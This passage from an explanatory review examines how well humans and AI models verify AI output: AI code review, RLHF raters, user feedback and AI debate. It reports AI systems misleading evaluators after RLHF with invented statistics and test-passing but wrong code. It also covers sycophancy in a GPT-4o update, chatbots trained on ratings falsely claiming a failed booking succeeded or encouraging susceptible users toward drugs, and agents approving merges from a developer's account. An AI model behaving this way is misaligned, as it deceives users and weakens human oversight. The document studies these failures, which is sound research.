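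Developers may ignore a correct warning because it looks trivial, or because ignoring a program is less awkward than ignoring a colleague. They may also accept bad suggestions. Adoption is therefore a rough guide to usefulness and can't substitute for q, the share of missed errors that a second checker catches.

An AI review costs little to run, but for every AI suggestion that developers in these projects adopted, they had about five others to read, skim or dismiss. If most of those were false alarms, the main burden of the review was the time developers spent on them. A team that learns to ignore the comments saves that time but also misses the useful suggestions.

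AI reviewers also look for different things than human reviewers do. Zhong and colleagues found that more than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments suggested improvements to the code or pointed out defects. Human reviewers did this too, but they also asked why the author had done something, discussed tests and explained how the project worked. Asking a question such as "Do the accountants want this rounded per line?" can reveal that the request itself was mistaken. An AI reviewer that comments only on the code is better placed to find mistakes in how the agent carried out the request than mistakes in the request.

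Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied what happened to agents' pull requests after review. Among those with comments but no formal decision from a reviewer, maintainers merged 45.2% of the 281 that only AI reviewers had commented on and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. The researchers blame noisy feedback, because most AI comments on abandoned pull requests didn't mention a serious problem.

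A simpler explanation is that maintainers may not have wanted these pull requests, so only the AI reviewer commented. The study also didn't measure how noisy the AI comments were on merged pull requests, so it can't show that noise lowered the merge rate. And a low merge rate isn't necessarily a bad sign, because a good reviewer should stop bad code.

All these figures come from pull requests in 2025 or earlier. Coding agents and AI reviewers have improved a great deal since then, so the adoption rates are probably too low for the tools teams use in late 2026. However, these improvements don't settle whether an AI reviewer's mistakes are independent of the author's.

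### AI reviewers that share the author's blind spots

When an AI reviews code written by an AI agent, the author and reviewer are often the same product. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 248,641 agent pull requests that an AI had reviewed between January 2024 and April 2026. The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of them, and in most of those cases the product was Copilot. The AI-reviewed pull requests were only about 9% of the 2.8 million agent pull requests identified in the study, and people may also have reviewed some of them.

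Products from different companies can use the same model, and a single product can switch between several models. Public records rarely show which model wrote or reviewed a change, so nobody can tell from these counts how often a model checked its own work.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that such a check adds little. An AI reviewer without a separate statement of what the code should do can only compare the code with itself. If the reviewer and the code's author also belong to the same model family, they learned from much the same material in much the same way. Whatever misled the author will probably mislead the reviewer, so the two together will miss almost as many errors as one alone. In the terms used for human checkers, q would be close to zero.

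Some evidence suggests that different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Models agreed more often if they came from the same developer or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different developers.

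This last result weakens the case for having one excellent model check another from a rival firm. Better models make fewer mistakes, but if they increasingly make the same ones, a second model will catch a smaller share of them. Part of the agreement may arise because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and capable models are more likely to choose those. Whatever the cause, a team that relies on the second model to catch the first model's mistakes can miss the ones both models make.

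Ron and colleagues and Nogueira and colleagues also found shared failures in programs that AI wrote. But all these studies tested models on answering questions or writing programs, not on reviewing, and a model may recognise a mistake that it would also have made. People can do this, as many participants did in the experiment by Trouche and colleagues when they unknowingly rejected their own arguments. An AI reviewer also starts without the long conversation that led the author to its solution, and it can run the code to see whether it fails.

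There is little evidence that AI reviewers are more lenient with code written by their own product. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb compared how many comments four AI reviewers left on pull requests from their own product and from others. Three left 58% to 65% more comments on their own product's pull requests, though a small number of heavily discussed pull requests accounted for most of the difference. The fourth left about the same number on both. But a reviewer can leave many comments about style and still miss a serious error that it is also prone to make.

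Selvanayagam and Ghaleb describe an experiment that would show how much it helps to have a different model review AI-written code. Researchers would plant known faults in realistic pull requests, have them reviewed by the model that wrote the code, a related model and an unrelated one, and compare the faults each reviewer found. For the result to apply to real work, the pull requests should also include mistakes that the authoring model makes on its own, because it may easily spot planted faults that it would never make.

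Until someone runs this test, a team can depend less on the reviewer's model by giving the reviewer something to check the code against, such as written requirements, examples with known answers or real customer data. This follows from the argument in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, and it would also help a human reviewer. It won't help if the requirements are wrong, because the author and the reviewer will both follow them.

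### Approvals without a known reviewer

Even a count of human reviews can include reviews made by agents. At Manji's startup, Bashi AI, agents using Manji's account submitted the only valid approval for 71 of 263 merges. In 57 of those 71, the code also carried a marker showing that an agent had helped write it. GitHub's record of each of these 57 shows a developer proposing a change and a colleague approving it, although an agent may have done most of both the writing and the reviewing.

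Since nobody recorded which of these decisions Manji had made personally, the 71 approvals can't be counted as human reviews or as AI reviews.

One of the company's two engineers approved each of the other 192 merges, but these reviews weren't purely human either. One engineer described having agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to post them, usually after reading "a good part of the diff, but not every line". This process checks the problems the agents reported, but it is a much weaker check on those they overlooked, as with the students who searched circuit boards after a robot had marked the defects it found.

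A team could avoid some of this confusion by giving agents their own accounts and accepting required approvals only from people's accounts, as Manji recommends. That would show who submitted an approval, but not how much of the code they had read.

Bashi AI is tiny, and nobody knows how common its practice is elsewhere. But researchers who count reviews from account records would have trouble detecting it. The study by He and colleagues excluded bot accounts and reviews that looked like templates. An agent's approval with no text, sent from a developer's own account, could pass both filters and be counted as a human approval.

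## Paid raters and end users as judges of chatbot answers

When people judge a chatbot's answers, the developer may train the chatbot on their verdicts, so the kinds of error they often accept can become more common in the answers everyone gets. By contrast, a code reviewer who approves a faulty patch usually harms only one project.

Users who check an answer before following it are doing self-verification, while paid raters are separate verifiers.

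### How ratings train a chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements to train a chatbot:

1. People read a question with two answers and choose the answer they think is better.
2. The developer trains a second AI system, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score.
3. The chatbot writes new answers, and the reward model scores them.
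4. The developer's software adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely, then repeats the last two steps many times.

In the usual version of step 2, the prediction depends on the difference between the two scores. If answers A and B score a and b, the predicted chance that people prefer A is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. If one leads by a point, its chance is about 73%. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit people's actual choices as closely as possible.

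None of these steps tests whether an answer is correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between an answer's correctness, a person's approval of it, and the reward model's score, which imitates that approval. RLHF increases the score. If raters miss a certain kind of error, the reward model will probably score answers containing it too highly, and the chatbot will produce more of them. Likewise, if raters mark down correct but unwelcome answers, the chatbot will give fewer of those.

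Developers combine human ratings with other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, safety and whether users like an answer among the things the company takes into account. Developers also train on material written by AI, but human feedback still plays a central role, according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*

### What raters and users know

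Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can deduct a home office from their taxes. A paid rater judging the answer has instructions on what to look for and perhaps a few minutes to consult the official guidance. But the rater doesn't know whether the person is employed or self-employed unless the question mentions it, and loses nothing if the person pays a penalty because of a wrong answer.

A user who asks a chatbot a tax question knows their own situation and would pay the penalty for a mistake. But they asked because they didn't know the rules, and if they rate the answer at all, they probably do so long before the tax office examines the return. They can also click "thumbs down" for any reason, including that they had hoped for a different answer.

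A developer can give raters a small stake by paying them more for correct judgements. This works only for questions whose answers the developer already knows, and the most a rater can lose is part of the fee.

### Raters with three or ten minutes

Wen and colleagues tested how well people with limited time could judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. The evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which most people would need around 15 minutes to read.

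In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could write their own tests and run the program. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgements, such as $3 instead of $1.50 for a reading question. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One imitated people's ratings of similar answers, and the other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter their own questions and choose between two chatbots' replies. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

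| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena choices | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column shows the miss rate, which the researchers calculated only for questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Training barely changed the model's accuracy, but evaluators approved its answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often afterward. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance.

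The errors had become harder to find after RLHF, and the evaluators hadn't become careless. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds on average, compared with 540). Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent, and some included invented statistics that evaluators found convincing.

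Training changed the wrong programs in a similar way. Before training, they typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some passed all of the evaluator's three to five tests but still failed the full set. The wrong programs also became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on tests. A few simple tests can be a reasonable check on a program, but they are a much weaker check once the model has been trained to pass similar tests.

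### Doubts about the training

Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF would have this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the reading task. They found that the reward models never received the passage and so couldn't distinguish a true answer from a plausible one. The model in training received only the beginning of each passage, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When the researchers re-ran the training, the model chose the same option almost every time, whatever the question.

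They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full passages, a newer model and some other changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. In both runs, the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes Wen and colleagues' reply. They argue that many companies have to shorten texts to save computing power, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates real raters, who don't have time to check long documents. The second point is reasonable for raters who can't check at all. But the evaluators in the study did have the passage, and a developer who wanted correct answers would be unlikely to train a model on questions it had no means of answering.

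The critics repeated only one of the three versions and didn't test people again. For programming, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short and that a length limit might have encouraged dense code. But they would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the result.

The study therefore gives weak evidence about how often normal training makes a chatbot misleading, but better evidence about raters. Even before RLHF, experienced people who were paid for accuracy accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong answers in the comparison. The study didn't vary the time limit, so it can't show how many more errors they would have caught with an hour. But the dataset's creators established the right answers to the reading questions by asking several people without time limits, which suggests that time was a large part of the problem.

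### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault called sycophancy. According to OpenAI, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished releasing this version on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

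The GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal generally useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The other changes involved the model's memory of past conversations and more recent data, so thumbs ratings were probably only part of the cause. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

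Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small share of ordinary users, whose ratings and behaviour suggested that they liked it, but some of its expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and its other automatic tests looked good. The company released the model based on the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

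In this rare case, users and separate verifiers judged the same chatbot, and the verifiers came closer to finding the fault, though they didn't identify it clearly. Some were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. They also had more experience than the users, probably spent longer on the task and knew the company's rules for how the model should behave. Any of these differences could explain why they noticed more.

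Users also noticed the problem. After the release, OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Users' average ratings had supported the release, but their feedback helped once OpenAI was looking for problems.

### Training a chatbot to please its users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined what could happen if a developer trained a chatbot mainly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used AI models to play the users and repeatedly trained a chatbot on the resulting ratings.

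In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool failed. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot reported the failure (a false alarm) and good ratings when it falsely said the booking had succeeded (a miss). They couldn't see the tool, so they couldn't detect the lie. After training on these ratings, the chatbot often claimed success or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

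In another setting, simulated users asked for support with personal problems such as a temptation to use drugs. Most rated responsible advice highly, but some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. Even when only 2% of users were in the second group, the chatbot identified them from details in the conversation and encouraged them to give in, while it treated everyone else properly. An average rating across all users would hardly reveal this.

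Paid raters offer some protection regardless of their skill, because the chatbot usually has no information about who will rate its answer and so can't adapt it to one rater's weaknesses. It can still exploit weaknesses that most raters share. The protection largely disappears if raters hold their own conversations with the chatbot, because it can then learn about them as they talk.

The researchers also had a separate AI model check the ratings by reading each conversation and removing those it considered harmful from the training data. This often helped, but not reliably. In the booking setting, the filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder to detect.

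No real people took part in the study, and the researchers chose situations in which bad behaviour would earn good ratings. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted deception, but they can't show how many real users would reward it.

### Whether people prefer flattering answers

Experiments with people support part of the assumption. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved of the person's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that the researchers had set to either endorse or disapprove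 of their behaviour.

Participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the experiments where the researchers compared only AI replies, flattery made participants about 13% more inclined to bring similar questions back to the model. It also made them surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. In an exploratory analysis of the letters participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

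These results fit the idea that users miss errors that please them, but the third experiment supports it less than it may seem to. Nobody independently judged who was at fault in the participants' real conflicts, so the flattering reply may sometimes have been correct. In the other two experiments, outsiders had judged the behaviour to be wrong, but participants only imagined having a stake. The researchers also didn't ask a third group to rate the same replies as uninvolved outsiders. Such a group could have shown whether being in the dispute, even in imagination, made people worse judges, or whether people rate agreeable replies highly anyway.

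Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, used AI to classify more than 500,000 user-rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, or in which users left moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Users gave these potentially harmful conversations a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. In a separate sample of ordinary use, even the most common type of severe case occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

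The ratings differed when a conversation contained signs that harm had occurred. Some users had sent a message the chatbot drafted, for example to a partner, and came back to say they regretted it. Conversations showing this kind of harm had a much lower share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But where users appeared to have adopted a false belief, the share was still above average, presumably because they hadn't realised the belief was false.

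Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers identified the cases. They often classed an action as harmful because the user expressed regret, and people who regret following advice will naturally rate it badly. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. Still, these conversations suggest that acting on an answer improves a user's judgement of it only if the result reveals the mistake.

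### Judging after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the effect of timing more directly. They argue that a person who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the chatbot's words influence that prediction. A false promise therefore improves the rating, unless the rater learns the outcome first.

The researchers trained two versions of a shopping chatbot on feedback from an AI model that played the customer and compared the chatbot's replies. The simulated customer judged one version's advice right after deciding what to buy, and the other's only after finding out whether the product met its needs.

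They then recruited 200 people to play customers with a particular requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The participants couldn't see the relevant features, so they had to ask the chatbot about them. They decided whether to buy, rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Finally, they could return the product.

The researchers also scored each decision. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

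| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Average decision score | Regretted decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Participants rated the two chatbots about equally before they knew the outcome, although those who used the first chatbot would have done better on average by buying nothing. After learning the outcome, they rated it more than a point lower. The raters, their expertise, their small stake and the advice were all the same, so learning the outcome explains the change.

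This separates who judges an answer from when they judge it, two questions that the choice between raters and users usually mixes together. A paid rater who sees how the advice turned out may judge it better than a user who clicks "thumbs up" as soon as the answer appears. The training results also suggest that a simulated outcome can help, as long as the simulator relies on the product's actual features and not on the chatbot's claims about them.

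A shopping game is an easy case, however, because the outcome was a single fact that participants learned at once. A wrong answer about taxes might not be discovered for years, and a patient may recover or get worse whether or not the advice was good. Raters can learn from such outcomes only if someone simulates them correctly.

Outcomes are also more likely to show users that they followed bad advice than that they rejected good advice, which they often never discover. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't find out that the chatbot had wrongly put them off a suitable product.

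### Different people judging the same answers

A few studies have asked paid crowdworkers (people who do small tasks online) and experts to judge the same texts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared their ratings of supportive replies to people with personal problems. In 48% of the conversations where experts typically found the reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. Only one of several crowdworkers had to disagree with the experts for a conversation to count, but another dataset in the study shows a similar gap. Crowdworkers saw a strong attempt to interpret the person's feelings in 50% of those conversations, and experts in only 20%.

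Hiring more crowdworkers would help if their mistakes were random, because random mistakes tend to cancel out. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) gives an example where the mistakes were not random. Crowdworkers' ratings of the same summaries had a correlation of about 0.6 with one another, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, but their overall ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with the experts'. A larger panel of similar crowdworkers would give a more consistent result, but not one much closer to the experts'.

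Crowdworkers also disagree among themselves on other tasks. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) examined judgements of answers based on retrieved documents and found that agreement among crowdworkers was only 0.21, even after correcting for how competent each one seemed. Experts rated two answers as equally good more often than crowdworkers, who tended to choose one. A reward model trained on such choices may learn preferences that better-informed judges wouldn't have.

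These comparisons concern empathy, summaries and general usefulness, where even the experts' verdict is a matter of judgement. They don't report how often raters missed false statements. None of them included the people who had asked for the answers, so they can't show whether a user would have agreed with the experts or the crowdworkers.

### Stake, expertise and time

The evidence suggests that paid raters mainly miss errors that take more time to find than they have, such as an invented statistic or a program that fails only on unusual inputs. Raters without training in the subject may also miss errors an expert would notice. They probably miss errors that depend on facts the user left out of the question, since they don't know those facts, but none of these studies measured this.

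End users are more likely than paid raters to miss errors that flatter them or that happen out of sight, like a failed booking. They can also catch mistakes that no rater could see, because they eventually learn whether a recipe worked or a message ended a friendship. But they don't know this yet if they rate the answer right after reading it.

It is much less clear whether having a stake makes people better or worse judges, because the main studies rarely varied it separately from everything else:

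| Evidence | Judges | Their stake | What differed between the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Paid evaluators | Part of their fee | The chatbot's training |
| OpenAI | Users and expert testers | Own use, or their job | Stake, expertise, time and instructions together |
| Cheng and colleagues | Recruited participants | An imagined or past conflict | Whether the reply flattered them |
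| Sharma and colleagues | Real users | Their own decisions | Nothing, since the study only observed them |
| Liang and colleagues | Recruited participants | An imagined purchase | The chatbot's training and the timing of the rating |

Only Liang and colleagues isolated a typical difference between raters and users, the timing of their judgments. Developers can act on that result without deciding which group judges better. They could ask users to rate advice a week later, or show paid raters what happened after someone followed it. They could also give raters more time for answers that contain statistics, quotations or code, or help them with methods such as AI debate.

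To measure how a personal stake affects judgement, researchers would have to give the same answers to the people who asked for them and to outsiders with equal knowledge, time and background information. The design of *What Users Cannot See* (2026) could serve as a starting point. Lay raters judged replies to people seeking emotional support, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of two experts. They counted separately how often the lay raters overlooked a behaviour that was present and how often they reported one that wasn't. Adding the people who had sought the support as raters would show which of these errors becomes more common when the answer is about the rater's own life.

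## Debate judges who must decide between AI arguments

A paid rater with three minutes to check an answer may never reach the one sentence that makes it wrong. In AI debate, a second AI system is meant to find that sentence and show it to the judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018 for questions on which AI systems know more than their human supervisors. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one.

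Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer and the judge questions it. Consultancy is closer to self-verification than debate is, because people do much the same when they ask a chatbot to defend its answer before they follow it. In most experiments, though, researchers choose which answer the consultant argues for, and they choose a wrong one half the time. In a variant called open consultancy, the AI argues for its own answer, as a chatbot does.

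### One question under both methods

Suppose a tenant's lease allows one pet with the landlord's written consent, and a judge who can't see the documents has to decide whether the tenant may keep a dog. An AI that has read them all argues that the tenant may. In a consultancy, the judge asks whether the lease sets any conditions. The AI replies that the tenant needs written consent and has an email from the landlord giving it. The answer sounds complete, and the judge accepts it.

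In a debate, a second AI argues that the tenant may not keep the dog, so it has a reason to quote the email in full, including the landlord's agreement to "an indoor cat". The first AI can reply that the lease makes no distinction between pets, and the judge can weigh that reply against the landlord's words. A judge in the consultancy could have found out about the cat by asking which animal the email mentioned, but would have had to think of the question.

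The second AI helps only if it finds the flaw. If it overlooks the email and argues about noise, the judge will probably still accept the wrong answer. And if the landlord had agreed to a dog, the second AI would still have to argue otherwise, and might talk the judge out of a correct answer.

### Judges who couldn't read the story

The early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard questions about science fiction stories. The human debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, could read the story and quote short passages, while the judges saw only the arguments and quotations. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time under debate and 74% under consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies.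 When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

The errors differed in the way the lease example would suggest. The consultant had obscured the relevant evidence in 52% of the mistakes under consultancy, while the honest debater had missed an important argument or passage in 46% of the mistakes under debate.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar stories with stronger AI debaters, and tested both people and AI models as judges:

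| What the judge had | Human judges' accuracy | AI judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The researchers also made the AI systems more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one a judge would probably prefer. This made AI judges more accurate under debate and less accurate under consultancy. More persuasive arguments therefore seem to help judges find the truth when both sides make them, at least when the debaters can quote from a text and software confirms that the quotations are genuine.

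Code reviewers and doctors can usually look at the evidence themselves. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested debate in that situation, with weaker AI models judging stronger ones on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge had the same information as the debaters. So some of the gain in the story experiments probably came from debaters fetching evidence, and less of it from judges reasoning better.

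### Claims about COVID-19

Judges of fictional stories have no opinions about the answer in advance. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people do, COVID-19. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about it and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether claims were true or false, for example that home-made cloth masks block airborne germs less well than surgical masks. They gave verdicts before and after three rounds of argument from one or two copies of GPT-4o. Whether they heard from one copy or two, the judges could ask questions, and the AI systems had reference sources to cite.

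| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was large among mainstream judges, but the difference among sceptical judges could be due to chance. Mainstream judges did badly under consultancy because they often switched from a right answer to a wrong one. They did this in 22.9% of their consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of their debate sessions.

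The paper's figures imply that, under consultancy, judges accepted the consultant's answer in 144 of the 230 sessions where it was wrong, a miss rate of 63%. They rejected its answer in 35 of the 218 sessions where it was right, a false-alarm rate of 16%. Under debate, judges chose the wrong side about 30% of the time.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which ten are wrong, and people check them as well as these judges did. Suppose also that debate judges do equally well whether the chatbot's own answer was right or wrong. The errors would then be roughly:

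| | Questioning one AI | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (misses) | 6 | 3 |
| Correct answers rejected (false alarms) | 14 | 27 |

Debate would halve the number of wrong answers people accept and nearly double the number of right answers they reject. The comparison is rough, because people who knew that the chatbot was right 90% of the time would probably accept more of its answers, both right and wrong. But it shows why a higher score in an experiment where half the answers are wrong doesn't guarantee better decisions when few answers are wrong.

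### Unfamiliar science

For their own experiment, published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues chose subjects that few people know well, such as mirror molecules and exascale computers. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. For one pair of statements, the judge had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or gave up research into them as unworkable. The debaters relied on what the model already knew and had no hidden text to quote from.

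Among the 92 people in the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen changed from a wrong answer to a right one, and four did the reverse. Among the 80 people who questioned a single AI consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, even though their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The debate group started below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, so some of its rise may be regression to the mean. Its final score is also not clearly above 50% for a group of this size. Two other groups read debates before a discussion, and their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54%. Neither rise was statistically significant alone, but the three groups together improved by about ten percentage points, which is probably a better estimate of the effect than the debate group's sixteen. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no subject specialists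 checked them.

Several AI models judged the same debates, with mixed results:

| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma, a small model, were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. Many of the facts were probably in these models' training data, so debate could help them less than it helped people and could turn more of their correct answers into wrong ones. Gemma may also have been too weak to evaluate the arguments. This explanation is tentative because the researchers didn't vary the gap in ability between debaters and judges separately from other factors.

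### Panels of judges

A panel can outvote one judge's mistake. If three judges are each right with probability p, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time. If the judges are misled and each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, which is worse than relying on a single judge.

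Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three judges who had read the same debate and counted each group's votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The judges had answered individually and didn't know that anyone would combine their votes.

These are the highest scores in the human experiments, but most of the improvement came from the debate. About 59% of individual judges were right after reading a debate. If their mistakes were unrelated, a majority of three would be right about 63% of the time, close to what the simple vote achieved. An organisation that used three judges instead of one would gain about four percentage points in accuracy but triple the work.

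Discussion did not make judges more accurate. In one experiment, small groups of people read the debate and then talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. When three copies of the same AI model had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In similar panels that did not have to agree, a judge who was the only one with the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while a judge who was the only one with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. The copies tended to follow the majority whether it was right or not.

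Panels of seven judges drawn from different AI models improved their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. The judges also had different personas, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven had no reliable effect on accuracy.

### Judges who expect the AI to be right

Unlike most debate judges, someone checking a good chatbot has a reason to favour one side, because they know the chatbot is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people in this position. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes, so a person who trusts the AI may check its answer by looking for reasons to agree.

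In the first of two experiments, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban (a constructed language) after talking to an AI model whose own answers were right 75% of the time. They all got tips on questioning it, such as asking for specific facts before a verdict. Half of them also read arguments the AI had written for both possible answers, a very short form of debate.

People who read both arguments answered correctly 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. Neither group was more accurate than the AI alone, and the arguments did not significantly increase how much people improved. The arguments seemed to help on questions the AI got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

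The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each, they saw an answer from GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%.

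A participant who accepted every AI answer without reading it would have scored 75% and saved about 16 hours. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answers and scored 73% on average. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who had seen the AI's answers, but the group is too small to show that seeing those answers lowered the other participants' scores.

The list may have failed because it was poor. Subject experts thought only about 40% of its points would lead a beginner in a useful direction. But the research itself also failed when participants most needed it, because they became more confident in the AI's wrong answers after looking things up.

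Recchia and colleagues suggest how this could happen. An AI's answer usually contains several claims, and many are true even when the conclusion is false. Someone who confirms that a surgical procedure exists and that surgeons use it for the patient's condition may feel surer of the whole answer without having checked whether the procedure suits this patient. An unbiased reader can also end up at misleading sources when a question is hard, so confirmation bias isn't the only possible explanation.

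The shorter published version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), warns that these results cover only simple aids and provide little evidence about longer debates. It also re-examines an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot did better than either alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly sent fewer messages on average than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 against 5.6). The successful participants may have answered what they knew and trusted the chatbot for the rest, although harder questions could also have led to longer conversations.

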